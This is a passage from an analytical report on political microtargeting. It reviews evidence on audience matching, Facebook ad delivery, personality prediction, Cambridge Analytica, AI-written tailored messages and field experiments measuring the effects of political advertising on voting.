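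Some wrong links agree by luck. Konitzer and Rothschild assume that this happens 10% of the time and that correct links always agree. If q is the share of correct links, then for Kochava:

0.236 = q + 0.10 × (1 − q), so q = 0.136 / 0.90 ≈ 15%

The estimated share for LiveRamp is 13%, but this is based on only 119 links, so on the same assumptions the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. It would also be higher if voter files or survey answers often had the wrong age. The data is also old, and phone identifiers became much scarcer after Apple began requiring apps in 2021 to ask permission before tracking users. Uploading email addresses directly to Facebook avoids this kind of link and may work better, but a campaign that knows only its match rate still can't tell whether it is reaching the people it meant to target.

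An operator without a list of people to target can choose them by their interests. The Internet Research Agency aimed its Facebook advertisements at Black Americans by selecting users interested in "Malcolm X" or "African-American history". In January 2022 Facebook removed many targeting options connected with race, religion and political affiliation. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that advertisers in that year's midterm elections still spent millions of dollars on ads targeted by substitutes, which were seemingly neutral interests that divide users by party or race. One was the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club*, which Facebook associated mostly with Black users, probably because it confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Facebook was wrong about what these users liked, but advertisers could still use the interest to find or exclude them. Where such data is scarce, an operator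 can profile places instead of people, as the Turkish platform aimed at Malaysia did with constituencies.

### The auction and the delivery algorithm

Carol is now in the campaign's audience, but she may never see its advertisement. Each time she opens Facebook, the company automatically runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because Facebook also considers how likely she is to respond to each advertisement. Few campaigns can afford to reach their whole audience, so in practice Facebook's delivery algorithm determines which part of it they reach.

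In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $13,000 on their own political advertisements to test who would see them. They gave Democratic, Republican and neutral advertisements the same budget and the same target audience of registered voters. Democrats made up more than 65% of the people who saw the Democratic advertisements, under 40% of those who saw the Republican ones and 47% of those who saw the neutral ones.

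Showing political advertisements to users on the other side also cost more. Among conservative users, 1,000 showings cost $15.39 for an advertisement for the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and $10.98 for one for Donald Trump. Users' reactions can't fully explain the pattern, because delivery was still skewed in a test where everyone saw the same neutral advertisement but Ali and colleagues led Facebook's system to believe that it linked to a particular candidate's website. The skew did not appear when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns. They could also test only their own advertisements, so the size of the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

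In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European elections in 25 countries, concentrating on those that did not target either sex. After adjusting for content, age targeting and other factors, they found that populist parties' advertisements reached a more male audience. Men's share of viewers minus women's was 6.2 points higher, so men made up about 3 points more of the audience. The parties may have caused some of this, for example by uploading lists of supporters who were mostly men. Ali and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the algorithm is responsible, because they controlled the targeting.

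Facebook charges advertisers least to reach people who already agree with them. This suits an operator who wants to mobilise sympathisers or raise money from them, but it is a serious obstacle for one trying to change minds.

### Inferring personality from online traces

Campaigns have also tried to predict people's personalities. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed that a person's Facebook Likes contain information about all five.

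The 58,466 American volunteers had shared their Likes through an app, and most had also taken a personality test. The researchers recorded which of 55,814 things each person had liked, then reduced these records to 100 broad patterns of taste. They used the patterns to predict each trait and tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

The correlation between predicted and tested scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. A correlation of 0 means the prediction is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. A campaign that used a prediction with a correlation of 0.40 to divide people into more and less extraverted halves would put about 63 out of 100 in the correct half, compared with 50 by coin toss. Kosinski and colleagues point out that the figure for openness is close to the 0.50 correlation between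 two sittings of the test, but this is partly because their 20-question test was not very reliable.

Politics was easier to predict. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could pick out the Democrat 85% of the time, which is a less demanding task than labelling one person at a time. The study included only people who stated their politics on their Facebook profiles.

A follow-up study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), became famous for the finding in its title. With 300 or more Likes, the computer judged people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did. But Quartz's *Facebook data know you better than your own mother* pointed out that the friends and relatives filled in only a 10-question form, while the volunteers had answered 100 questions about themselves. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence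 methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, a later review of many such studies found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait.

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can estimate personality from ordinary text without being trained for it. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, no better than those from Likes. The newest results conflict. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models the transcripts of 555 interviews about people's recent experiences. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, and some were negative. But in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven models to score video diaries and recordings of people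 saying whatever came to mind. The scores matched people's own ratings about as well as friends' ratings usually do, or better.

Differences in method could explain much of this. Zhu and colleagues measured each trait with only two questions, so even a perfect judge's ratings would have correlated only modestly with the measured scores. They also tested each model separately, whereas Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging several. But Wright and colleagues studied only about 160 people and took the figures for friends and family from other research, as the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* makes clear. LLMs can probably judge personality fairly well from a few minutes of candid speech. Most operators don't have such material, but a company whose chatbot people confide in does.

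A personality score also predicts only what a person is like, not how they will respond to a message. Even if Carol is anxious by temperament, a frightening advertisement may not change her vote. Only an experiment with tailored messages can show whether it would.

### Cambridge Analytica

The research on Likes interested Alexander Nix, who ran the British election consultancy SCL Elections and its American affiliate, Cambridge Analytica. Nix wanted to sell psychographic targeting, which selects people by inferred personality or values instead of age, place or party. SCL approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University who already had an app on Facebook. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data from their users and from those users' friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop this but gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable.

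Most of the details come from *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In the summer of 2014, a survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and connect the app to their Facebook accounts. Half at first refused to connect it. The organisers then promised that the app would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but it collected their Facebook IDs, which linked to their profiles. Kogan used the participants' answers and Likes to train a model and applied it to their friends, who had not taken the survey. He then matched the results to voter records and sent them to SCL.

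Figures for the number of people affected vary because they count different things. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, and the FTC estimates that it took data from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook estimates that up to 87 million people were affected worldwide. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters.

Cambridge Analytica advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, seized the firm's computers and described what it found in a final letter to Parliament. According to the ICO (2020), the firm's main datasets in September 2015 included these:

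| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | About 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook Likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality profiles | 30 million | 10 |

At most 30 million people could have been in all five rows, and even they would have had only about 4,100 data points each. The ICO concluded that the claim was probably exaggerated. Most of the data came from ordinary commercial suppliers, and most of the models came from free software that any data scientist could download. The ICO also thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data the firm had used to train its models. Internal messages showed that some employees also doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses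 were saying in public.

Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz in the 2016 Republican primaries and then for Donald Trump. In 2017 its executives told *The New York Times* that they had not used psychographics for Trump. The ICO, however, found signs that the firm had used similar models, based partly on predicted personality, with data from the Republican National Committee. It could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. Trump's campaign relied heavily on Facebook's standard tools. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that it ran up to 175,000 variants of an advertisement in a day and tried to discourage some Democrats from voting, neither of which required a psychological profile.

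In Britain, many people suspected that the firm had helped to win the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. The ICO found that the firm had done only a little work on membership data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), and that the data Kogan gave it could not have been used because they covered American voters. Some commentators treated the ICO's letter as a general acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter had answered a limited set of questions, and the ICO had fined the official Leave campaign £40,000 for breaking data law.

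Regulators punished the people and companies involved, though none of the cases depended on whether the targeting had worked. In December 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users (Hunton, *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*). Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and agreed to a $5 billion penalty in the United States for wider privacy failures. Nix settled with the FTC, and Britain banned him from running companies for seven years.

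Trump won the presidency by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so even a tiny effect from Cambridge Analytica's work could have decided the election. But the same applies to every other part of the campaign, and the narrow margin isn't evidence that the firm's profiles had any effect. The data is a better reason to think the firm mattered. A small company got personal information on tens of millions of people for little more than half a million dollars, and in 2019 the FTC believed that somebody still had copies of the data or of models built from it. Cobbe (2020) argues in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy* that the firm itself was a distraction from Facebook, which has far more data and decides who sees what.

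The case that the firm oversold itself is stronger. Its profiles depended on a method that was only modestly accurate in the original research, and its own staff were sceptical. Some uncertainty will remain because several senior figures refused to speak to the ICO and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. Even complete records would probably not settle the question, because there is no public evidence that Cambridge Analytica ran an experiment to measure the effect of its advertisements.

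## Does fitting a message to the person make it more persuasive?

Suppose a campaign has two messages and two groups of voters. Message A raises support by 3 percentage points in group 1, which makes up 60% of voters, and by 1 point in group 2. Message B raises it by 2 points in group 1 and 3 points in group 2. Sending everyone A raises support by an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 points, and sending everyone B raises it by 2.4. If the campaign sends each group the message that works better on it, the average is 3.0 points, 25% more than with B alone.

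This assumes that the campaign always knows which group a voter belongs to. If it gets this right for only 70% of each group and sends the others the wrong message, the average is 2.58, and most of the advantage has gone. For any share p that it gets right:

average effect = 0.6 × [3p + 2(1 − p)] + 0.4 × [3p + 1(1 − p)] = 1.6 + 1.4p

If p is below about 57%, the campaign would do better to send B to everyone. If p is 63%, the accuracy of a fairly good personality prediction from Facebook Likes, the average effect would be 2.48 points, only 0.08 points more than the campaign could get with no personal data.

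Choosing messages by group helps only if different groups respond best to different messages and the campaign can tell the groups apart. If one message worked best for every group, perfect data would not improve the choice of message, though it could still help the campaign decide whom to contact.

The example also shows why experiments on targeting are easy to misread. The apparent benefit depends on what the researchers compare it with:

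| What people in the comparison group receive | Average effect | Apparent advantage of perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong message for their group | 1.6 points | 88% |
| A message chosen at random | 2.3 points | 30% |
| The best single message | 2.4 points | 25% |

Only the comparison in the last row tests whether tailoring would help a campaign in practice, because any campaign can send everyone its best message instead. Many experiments use one of the other two comparisons.

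### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for psychographic targeting comes from three field experiments that Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017. Their Facebook advertisements reached about 3.5 million people. For a beauty retailer, they targeted women whose Likes were typical of extraverts or of introverts. The advertisement for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw an advertisement matched to their personality were about 50% more likely to buy something than women who saw a mismatched one. The absolute effect was tiny, since only 390 of the 3.1 million women bought anything. Only one of the three experiments, for a mobile game, compared a matched advertisement with an ordinary one, and the matched version led to about 20% more installations.

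In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the experiments by Matz and colleagues were not truly randomised. The researchers chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's delivery algorithm determined which members saw it. The extraverts who saw the extraverted advertisement may therefore have differed from the extraverts who saw the introverted one, for example by being keener shoppers. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. But Ali and colleagues later found that Facebook's delivery was skewed, which makes the objection serious.

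In a survey experiment, the researchers decide who sees which message, which avoids the problem. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports four such studies, in which political advertisements did slightly better when they matched the viewer's personality. In its simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, and going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. But people counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which they could do without changing their minds.

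Ratings are a poor substitute for the real outcome. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the personality an AI expressed when asking people for charitable donations. This changed how much people trusted the AI, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave. Stafford makes another criticism of the 2024 studies in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Some advertisements were much more persuasive than others, and these differences were far larger than the gain from matching. An operator with those advertisements would have gained more by choosing a good one than by learning people's personalities.

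The small advantage seems robust. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which personality-matched advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned viewers about the targeting.

### Matching by measured response

A campaign can match messages to people without a theory of personality by applying uplift modelling to several messages and sending each person the one with the largest predicted effect. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tried this in a 2023 study, which MIT News' *Study* describes. They showed more than 23,000 Americans video advertisements, some about universal basic income and some about an immigration bill, and trained a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the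 advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or the one the model selected for them.

The selected advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best single one. This is the strongest result for targeting, because Tappin and colleagues used the most demanding comparison. But a model that used one trait, such as party, did as well as models that used up to four. Party registration is a public record in many American states, so a campaign there could get the full benefit without buying any consumer profiles. The benefit also varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the model chose which policy to talk about.

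Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used a similar method six days before the 2020 US presidential election. About 1,500 people each saw one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model trained on their responses then picked the most damaging advertisement for each of another 900 people. On average, the targeting had no detectable effect. But among the 586 people who had no party and had not yet voted, it increased the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and reduced the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points.

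Jacobs-Harukawa calculates that a 7.1-point shift among unaligned voters would have reversed the result in Arizona, which Biden won by 0.3 points. Unaligned voters are 35.1% of the state's registered voters, so a shift that size among all of them would have taken about 2.5 points from Biden. Reaching about an eighth of them would have been enough if the effect lasted until they voted. There are also reasons to doubt the 7.1-point figure. Only two of the nine combinations of party and outcome showed clear effects, both large, and the one on voting was not statistically significant in a different type of analysis. The untargeted participants all took the survey before the targeted ones, so assignment was not random, although the two groups looked alike and the gap between them was under an hour. Targeting was compared with showing a random advertisement, although the five that Jacobs-Harukawa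 chose seemed about equally strong.

If people differ this much in what persuades them, large experiments on advertising should reveal it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere. The only sign that matching helped was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no equivalent pattern.

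Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for targeting. This is reasonable for presidential campaigns, because most voters have already made up their minds about the candidates. It may not apply to an immigration bill that few people have heard of, which could be why Tappin and colleagues found a larger benefit from targeting. Coppock and colleagues also didn't measure personality, so their results aren't direct evidence against psychographic targeting.

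Outside politics, more data has sometimes helped. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) estimated how well different messages would encourage people to choose efficient light bulbs. Targeting based on twenty facts about each person reduced the average energy intensity of their choices to 1.84 on the study's scale, compared with 1.88 for the best uniform message. With ten facts, most of this gain disappeared. Patterns in who responds to which message may be easier to find in shopping, where the desired behaviour is simple and the researcher can observe it. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out that a company learns whether you bought its product, while a campaign rarely learns how you voted.

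### Messages written by AI

Until recently, a campaign could use only the messages its staff had time to write, but an LLM can write a new one for each reader. In early 2024, Matz and colleagues reported that people found ChatGPT's messages more persuasive when the messages matched their personality or values. The seven studies were small, with 1,788 participants in total, and relied largely on participants' own ratings of the messages.

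A much larger experiment that year measured attitudes directly. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recruited 8,587 people and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some people got a message tailored to one to nine of their own traits, such as age, education and party. Others got one tailored to the wrong traits, one written with no information about them, or no message.

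| Message | Average effect on support |
|---|---|
| Written with no information about the reader | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to the reader's real traits | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to the wrong traits | 3.12 points |

The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. Judging by the reported P value, the true difference was probably between 3.6 points in favour of the generic messages and 0.8 points in favour of the tailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more traits made no detectable difference. The table also shows that the result depends on the comparison, because an experiment that tested only correct against incorrect tailoring would have favoured tailoring.

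Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have had mistaken ideas about what, say, older Republican women believe. Or it may have been right about the average member of a group but produced a stereotype that put off real members. Better models could overcome the second and third obstacles but not the first. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that the experiment doesn't show that AI personalisation can't work, since they had tested only one model with one way of prompting it.

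Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result with more information about each person, including religion, income, occupation and city. They ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in a generic message, a tailored message or a six-turn conversation. Most versions changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

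The most often cited evidence for AI tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes, each against either another participant or GPT-4. Half the opponents, human and AI, received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were trying to persuade. The researchers measured how far people moved toward their opponent's side, compared with debates between two humans who knew nothing about each other.

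| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% is the combined effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving it personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect and gives 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or about 49% higher odds. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) explains that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data may have helped a lot or not at all, and an experiment with 50 debates in each of its twelve conditions was too small to tell.

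*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still repeats the mistaken reading, citing the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. It also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but no such consensus exists. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that large studies, including experiments with chatbots, have found little benefit from personal data over a strong generic prompt.

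Newer results are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations. Personalised appeals raised no more money than generic ones in its first study, where the human writers had to write for several demographic groups, but they raised more in its second, where the writers addressed people from their own group. Appeals personalised for the wrong group did worst in both studies. LSE (2025) describes a study of messages about climate policy. Different groups prefer different climate measures, which should put a single message at a disadvantage, but very fine targeting was still not unusually persuasive.

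No meta-analysis has settled whether tailoring a message to the person makes it more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans, but they did not estimate the effect of tailoring. Most research on LLM persuasion has used generic messages.

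### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons and outcomes. Those that compared matched messages with mismatched ones, or asked people how persuasive a message seemed, have tended to favour tailoring. In studies that compared tailored messages with a good generic message and measured changes in attitude, the benefit is usually small or undetectable. The main exception is the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found.

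Their method used data on how thousands of people had responded to each advertisement, so they knew, for example, whether it worked better on Republicans. In the AI experiments, GPT-4 had only a list of traits and had to guess what would appeal to someone with them. That guess can be wrong even if the list is accurate. Carol, the nurse from the last section, might get a message about hospital funding when she cares much more about her property tax.

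Even a chatbot with no prior data tailors its arguments in conversation, because people tell it what they think and what they object to, and it can respond to those points. A demographic profile may therefore have less to add. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), attitudes changed slightly more in conversations where the AI tailored its messages, but this is only a correlation, and people who were easier to persuade may have told it more about themselves. The experiment by Argyle and colleagues can't separate the effect of tailoring to a profile from the effect of tailoring to what people say, because the chatbot that argued directly already had each participant's background.

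Most of these experiments could also have missed a modest benefit. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points or more between messages. In the example at the start of this section, perfect targeting added 0.6 points on top of 2.4. To detect a gain that small, they would have needed about six times as many people, or roughly 2,000 for each type of message. These experiments make a dramatic effect of AI tailoring unlikely, but they are not strong evidence against a gain of 0.6 points, which would matter to a campaign in a close race.

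### Testing many messages and sending everyone the best

Instead of finding the right message for each person, a campaign can look for the best message for everybody. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured how much this could achieve. They obtained all 146 advertising experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, in the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because the archive was complete, nobody could have left out disappointing results.

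| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The standard deviations estimate how much the advertisements really differed, after removing differences due to chance. On average they were about half the size of the mean effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% better or worse than average. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten advertisements will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it nearly 80% more persuasive than an average one. A campaign would gain less than this because it would sometimes pick the wrong advertisement based on its test results.

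It is hard to know which advertisement will be most persuasive without testing them. Research assistants rated the advertisements on features that academics and consultants believe are important, such as whether they were negative, made people angry, gave new facts or used ordinary people as speakers. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently across types of election. The only exception was how "pushy" an advertisement was. In 2020, pushier advertisements had larger effects on how much people liked the candidate, but not reliably on how they intended to vote. If professionals can't tell which advertisement will persuade the public in general, it would be surprising if they could tell which one will persuade a particular type of person.

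Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how many more votes a Senate campaign would win by testing its advertisements. They assumed that advertising normally costs $200 per vote gained, producing an advertisement costs $15,000 and each test participant costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million would win about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, an increase of about 32%. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it, an increase of about 61%. The richer campaign gains more because it can afford to test more advertisements and show the winner to more people. In the simulations, campaigns did best when they spent more than a tenth of their media budget on testing.

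Campaigns can achieve these gains without personal data about the voters who will see the advertisement, and they can still use targeting as well. Tappin and colleagues' experiment was itself a large message test, and targeting added to the benefit of choosing the best single advertisement. But they needed enough participants to estimate how each advertisement worked in different groups, whereas a simple test only has to estimate each advertisement's average effect. A campaign with a limited budget should therefore probably test more messages before it pays for more data about voters. AI could reduce the $15,000 cost of producing each advertisement, though the campaign would still have to pay test participants.

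The simulation's vote estimates are less certain than the survey results they are based on. People watched the advertisements in a survey and answered questions immediately afterwards. Several of the researchers had also worked for Swayable or had a financial interest in it. Hewitt and colleagues allow for smaller effects in real campaigns, but they assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks in the same proportion. If some advertisements have a strong effect at first that fades within days, a campaign could choose the one that tested best when another would have won more votes.

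## Have targeted advertisements changed how people vote?

In survey experiments, researchers show people an advertisement and question them minutes later. To learn whether advertising changes elections, they run field experiments, in which a campaign advertises to randomly chosen voters as it normally would and researchers later check what those voters did. In the United States, researchers can check turnout in state records, but they have to ask people whom they voted for.

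The 49 field experiments that Kalla and Broockman analysed in 2018 showed almost no average effect in general elections. Campaigns did sometimes persuade people months before an election, but the effect faded before anyone voted. They also had some success when they worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters and a candidate held unusually unpopular positions. This success gives some support to targeting, though such campaigns were rare.

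Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, usually in small amounts. One pollster complained that this was like feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection by testing a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

### Eight months of advertisements against Trump

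In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It used voter scores to find people who seemed to be wavering between the candidates, might or might not vote, and knew relatively little about politics. Before the campaign began, it set aside a random control group that would not be shown the advertisements. Researchers, nearly all of whom had worked for Acronym, later compared turnout among 1,711,547 people in the target group and 287,735 in the control group.

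Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjusting for past voting and other differences, Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that the campaign lowered turnout by 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.30 to a rise of 0.17. People who leaned towards Biden became 0.4 points more likely to vote, and people who leaned towards Trump became 0.3 points less likely. The difference of 0.7 points was only just statistically significant.

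Most of this difference came from early voting, where the gap was 1.0 points in Biden's favour. Among people who voted in person, it was 0.3 points in Trump's favour. The campaign therefore probably led some Biden supporters to vote earlier than they otherwise would have.

Even the successful part was expensive. The campaign cost about $2.68 for each of the 3.3 million people it tried to reach, so the 0.4-point rise in turnout among Biden leaners works out at about $670 per additional voter. Some of those additional voters would have voted for Trump.

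Acronym did not save its full list of targets, and the researchers could reconstruct only part of it, which left out everyone over 55. Facebook could match only 60% of the target group to accounts. It would not disclose whom it had matched, so Aggarwal and colleagues counted everyone Acronym had meant to reach, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper. The people Facebook matched saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

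Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the experiment's results from the original data and code in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. When they reanalysed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups who respond differently, they found larger effects, including a statistically significant average effect. They attribute the difference to the method and don't think it undermines the original findings.

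One possible source is the uneven way Acronym chose its control group. In the data analysed, the control group contained 37% of Black women aged 18 to 24, but only 2% of men over 34 who were neither Black nor Latino. Every analysis has to correct for this, and a slight error in the correction could matter when the effect is a fraction of a percentage point. The original analysis is easier to trust because it weights people by their known or closely estimated chance of being in each group.

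### How small an effect could the experiment have detected?

The statistical power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually want a power of 80%, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For a difference in turnout between two groups, the standard error is approximately:

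standard error = √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is turnout and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For the Acronym experiment, the formula gives a standard error of √[0.546 × 0.454 × (1/1,711,547 + 1/287,735)], or 0.10 percentage points. The reported standard error is 0.12 points, mainly because the uneven control group makes the comparison less precise. The experiment could therefore reliably detect an average effect of about 0.34 points or more.

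The 0.34-point figure is the smallest detectable effect across everyone Acronym tried to reach. If only the 60% whom Facebook matched saw the advertisements, the smallest detectable effect on them was 0.34 / 0.60, or about 0.6 points. The researchers think Facebook matched some voters to the wrong accounts, which would make it larger.

Acronym's target audience was only about 11% of registered voters in the five states. Suppose turnout in that audience fell by 0.34 points, and everyone who stayed at home would have voted for the same candidate. About four of every 10,000 registered voters would have stayed at home, or roughly 0.05% of the votes cast, which is a sixth of Biden's 0.3-point margin in Arizona. If the audience made up a similar share of Arizona's voters, reversing the result there through turnout alone would have required an effect of about 2 points, all on one side, which the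 experiment would easily have detected. The experiment could not detect people who switched candidates, and each of them changes the margin by two votes.

The experiment was less well suited to comparing Biden leaners with Trump leaners. The standard error of that difference was about 0.33 points, so the experiment had 80% power only for differences of at least 0.9 points. If the true difference was 0.7 points, as the researchers estimated, they had only about a 55% chance of getting a significant result. Significant results from tests with modest power tend to be overestimates, because an effect is less likely to reach significance when chance makes it look smaller. The true difference may well be under 0.7 points.

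### Six weeks without political advertisements

Both Acronym's targets and its control group still saw other groups' advertisements. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested what happens when people see no political advertisements on those platforms. Working with Meta, which owns both, they studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 election. For six weeks, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some users' feeds with other advertisements. For another group of Facebook users, it replaced only those that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of voters or visitors to their websites.

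The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of Trump, political knowledge, polarisation, participation or trust in the election. The effects on turnout and vote choice did not clearly differ for undecided voters, Black or Hispanic voters, or people who would normally have seen many political advertisements.

This may be partly because the campaigns weren't trying to persuade many people. In the unaltered Facebook feeds, Allcott and colleagues found that 46% of presidential advertisements were meant to raise money and 26% to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's advertisements. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

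The researchers found one sign that targeting changed votes, which they reasonably treat as a coincidence. When Meta removed only the advertisements that used the advertisers' own data, Trump gained 2.7 net votes per 100 people (his gains plus Biden's losses). But the researchers made 27 main comparisons, of which one or two would normally look significant by chance, and removing all political advertisements had no such effect.

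"No detectable effect" doesn't mean that the advertisements were a waste of money. The researchers estimate that they won each party 2 net votes per 100 of its own supporters, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. At the upper end of a related calculation, $1,000 of advertising would yield 30 net votes. An earlier study put the return on television advertising at about six. Allcott and colleagues also compared their estimate with those from five earlier field experiments:

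| Election | Net votes per 1,000 showings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Berlin state parliament, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| US House of Representatives, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |

No single estimate is clearly different from zero. Their average, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, is about 0.44 net votes per 1,000 showings, with a margin of error of 0.36 either way, so advertising probably does win a few votes. This average is rough because it treats six very different elections as one and depends mostly on the 2020 figure. It also can't hold for heavy advertising, because at that rate Acronym's 754 showings per person would have won 33 net votes from every 100 people,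 which is not credible.

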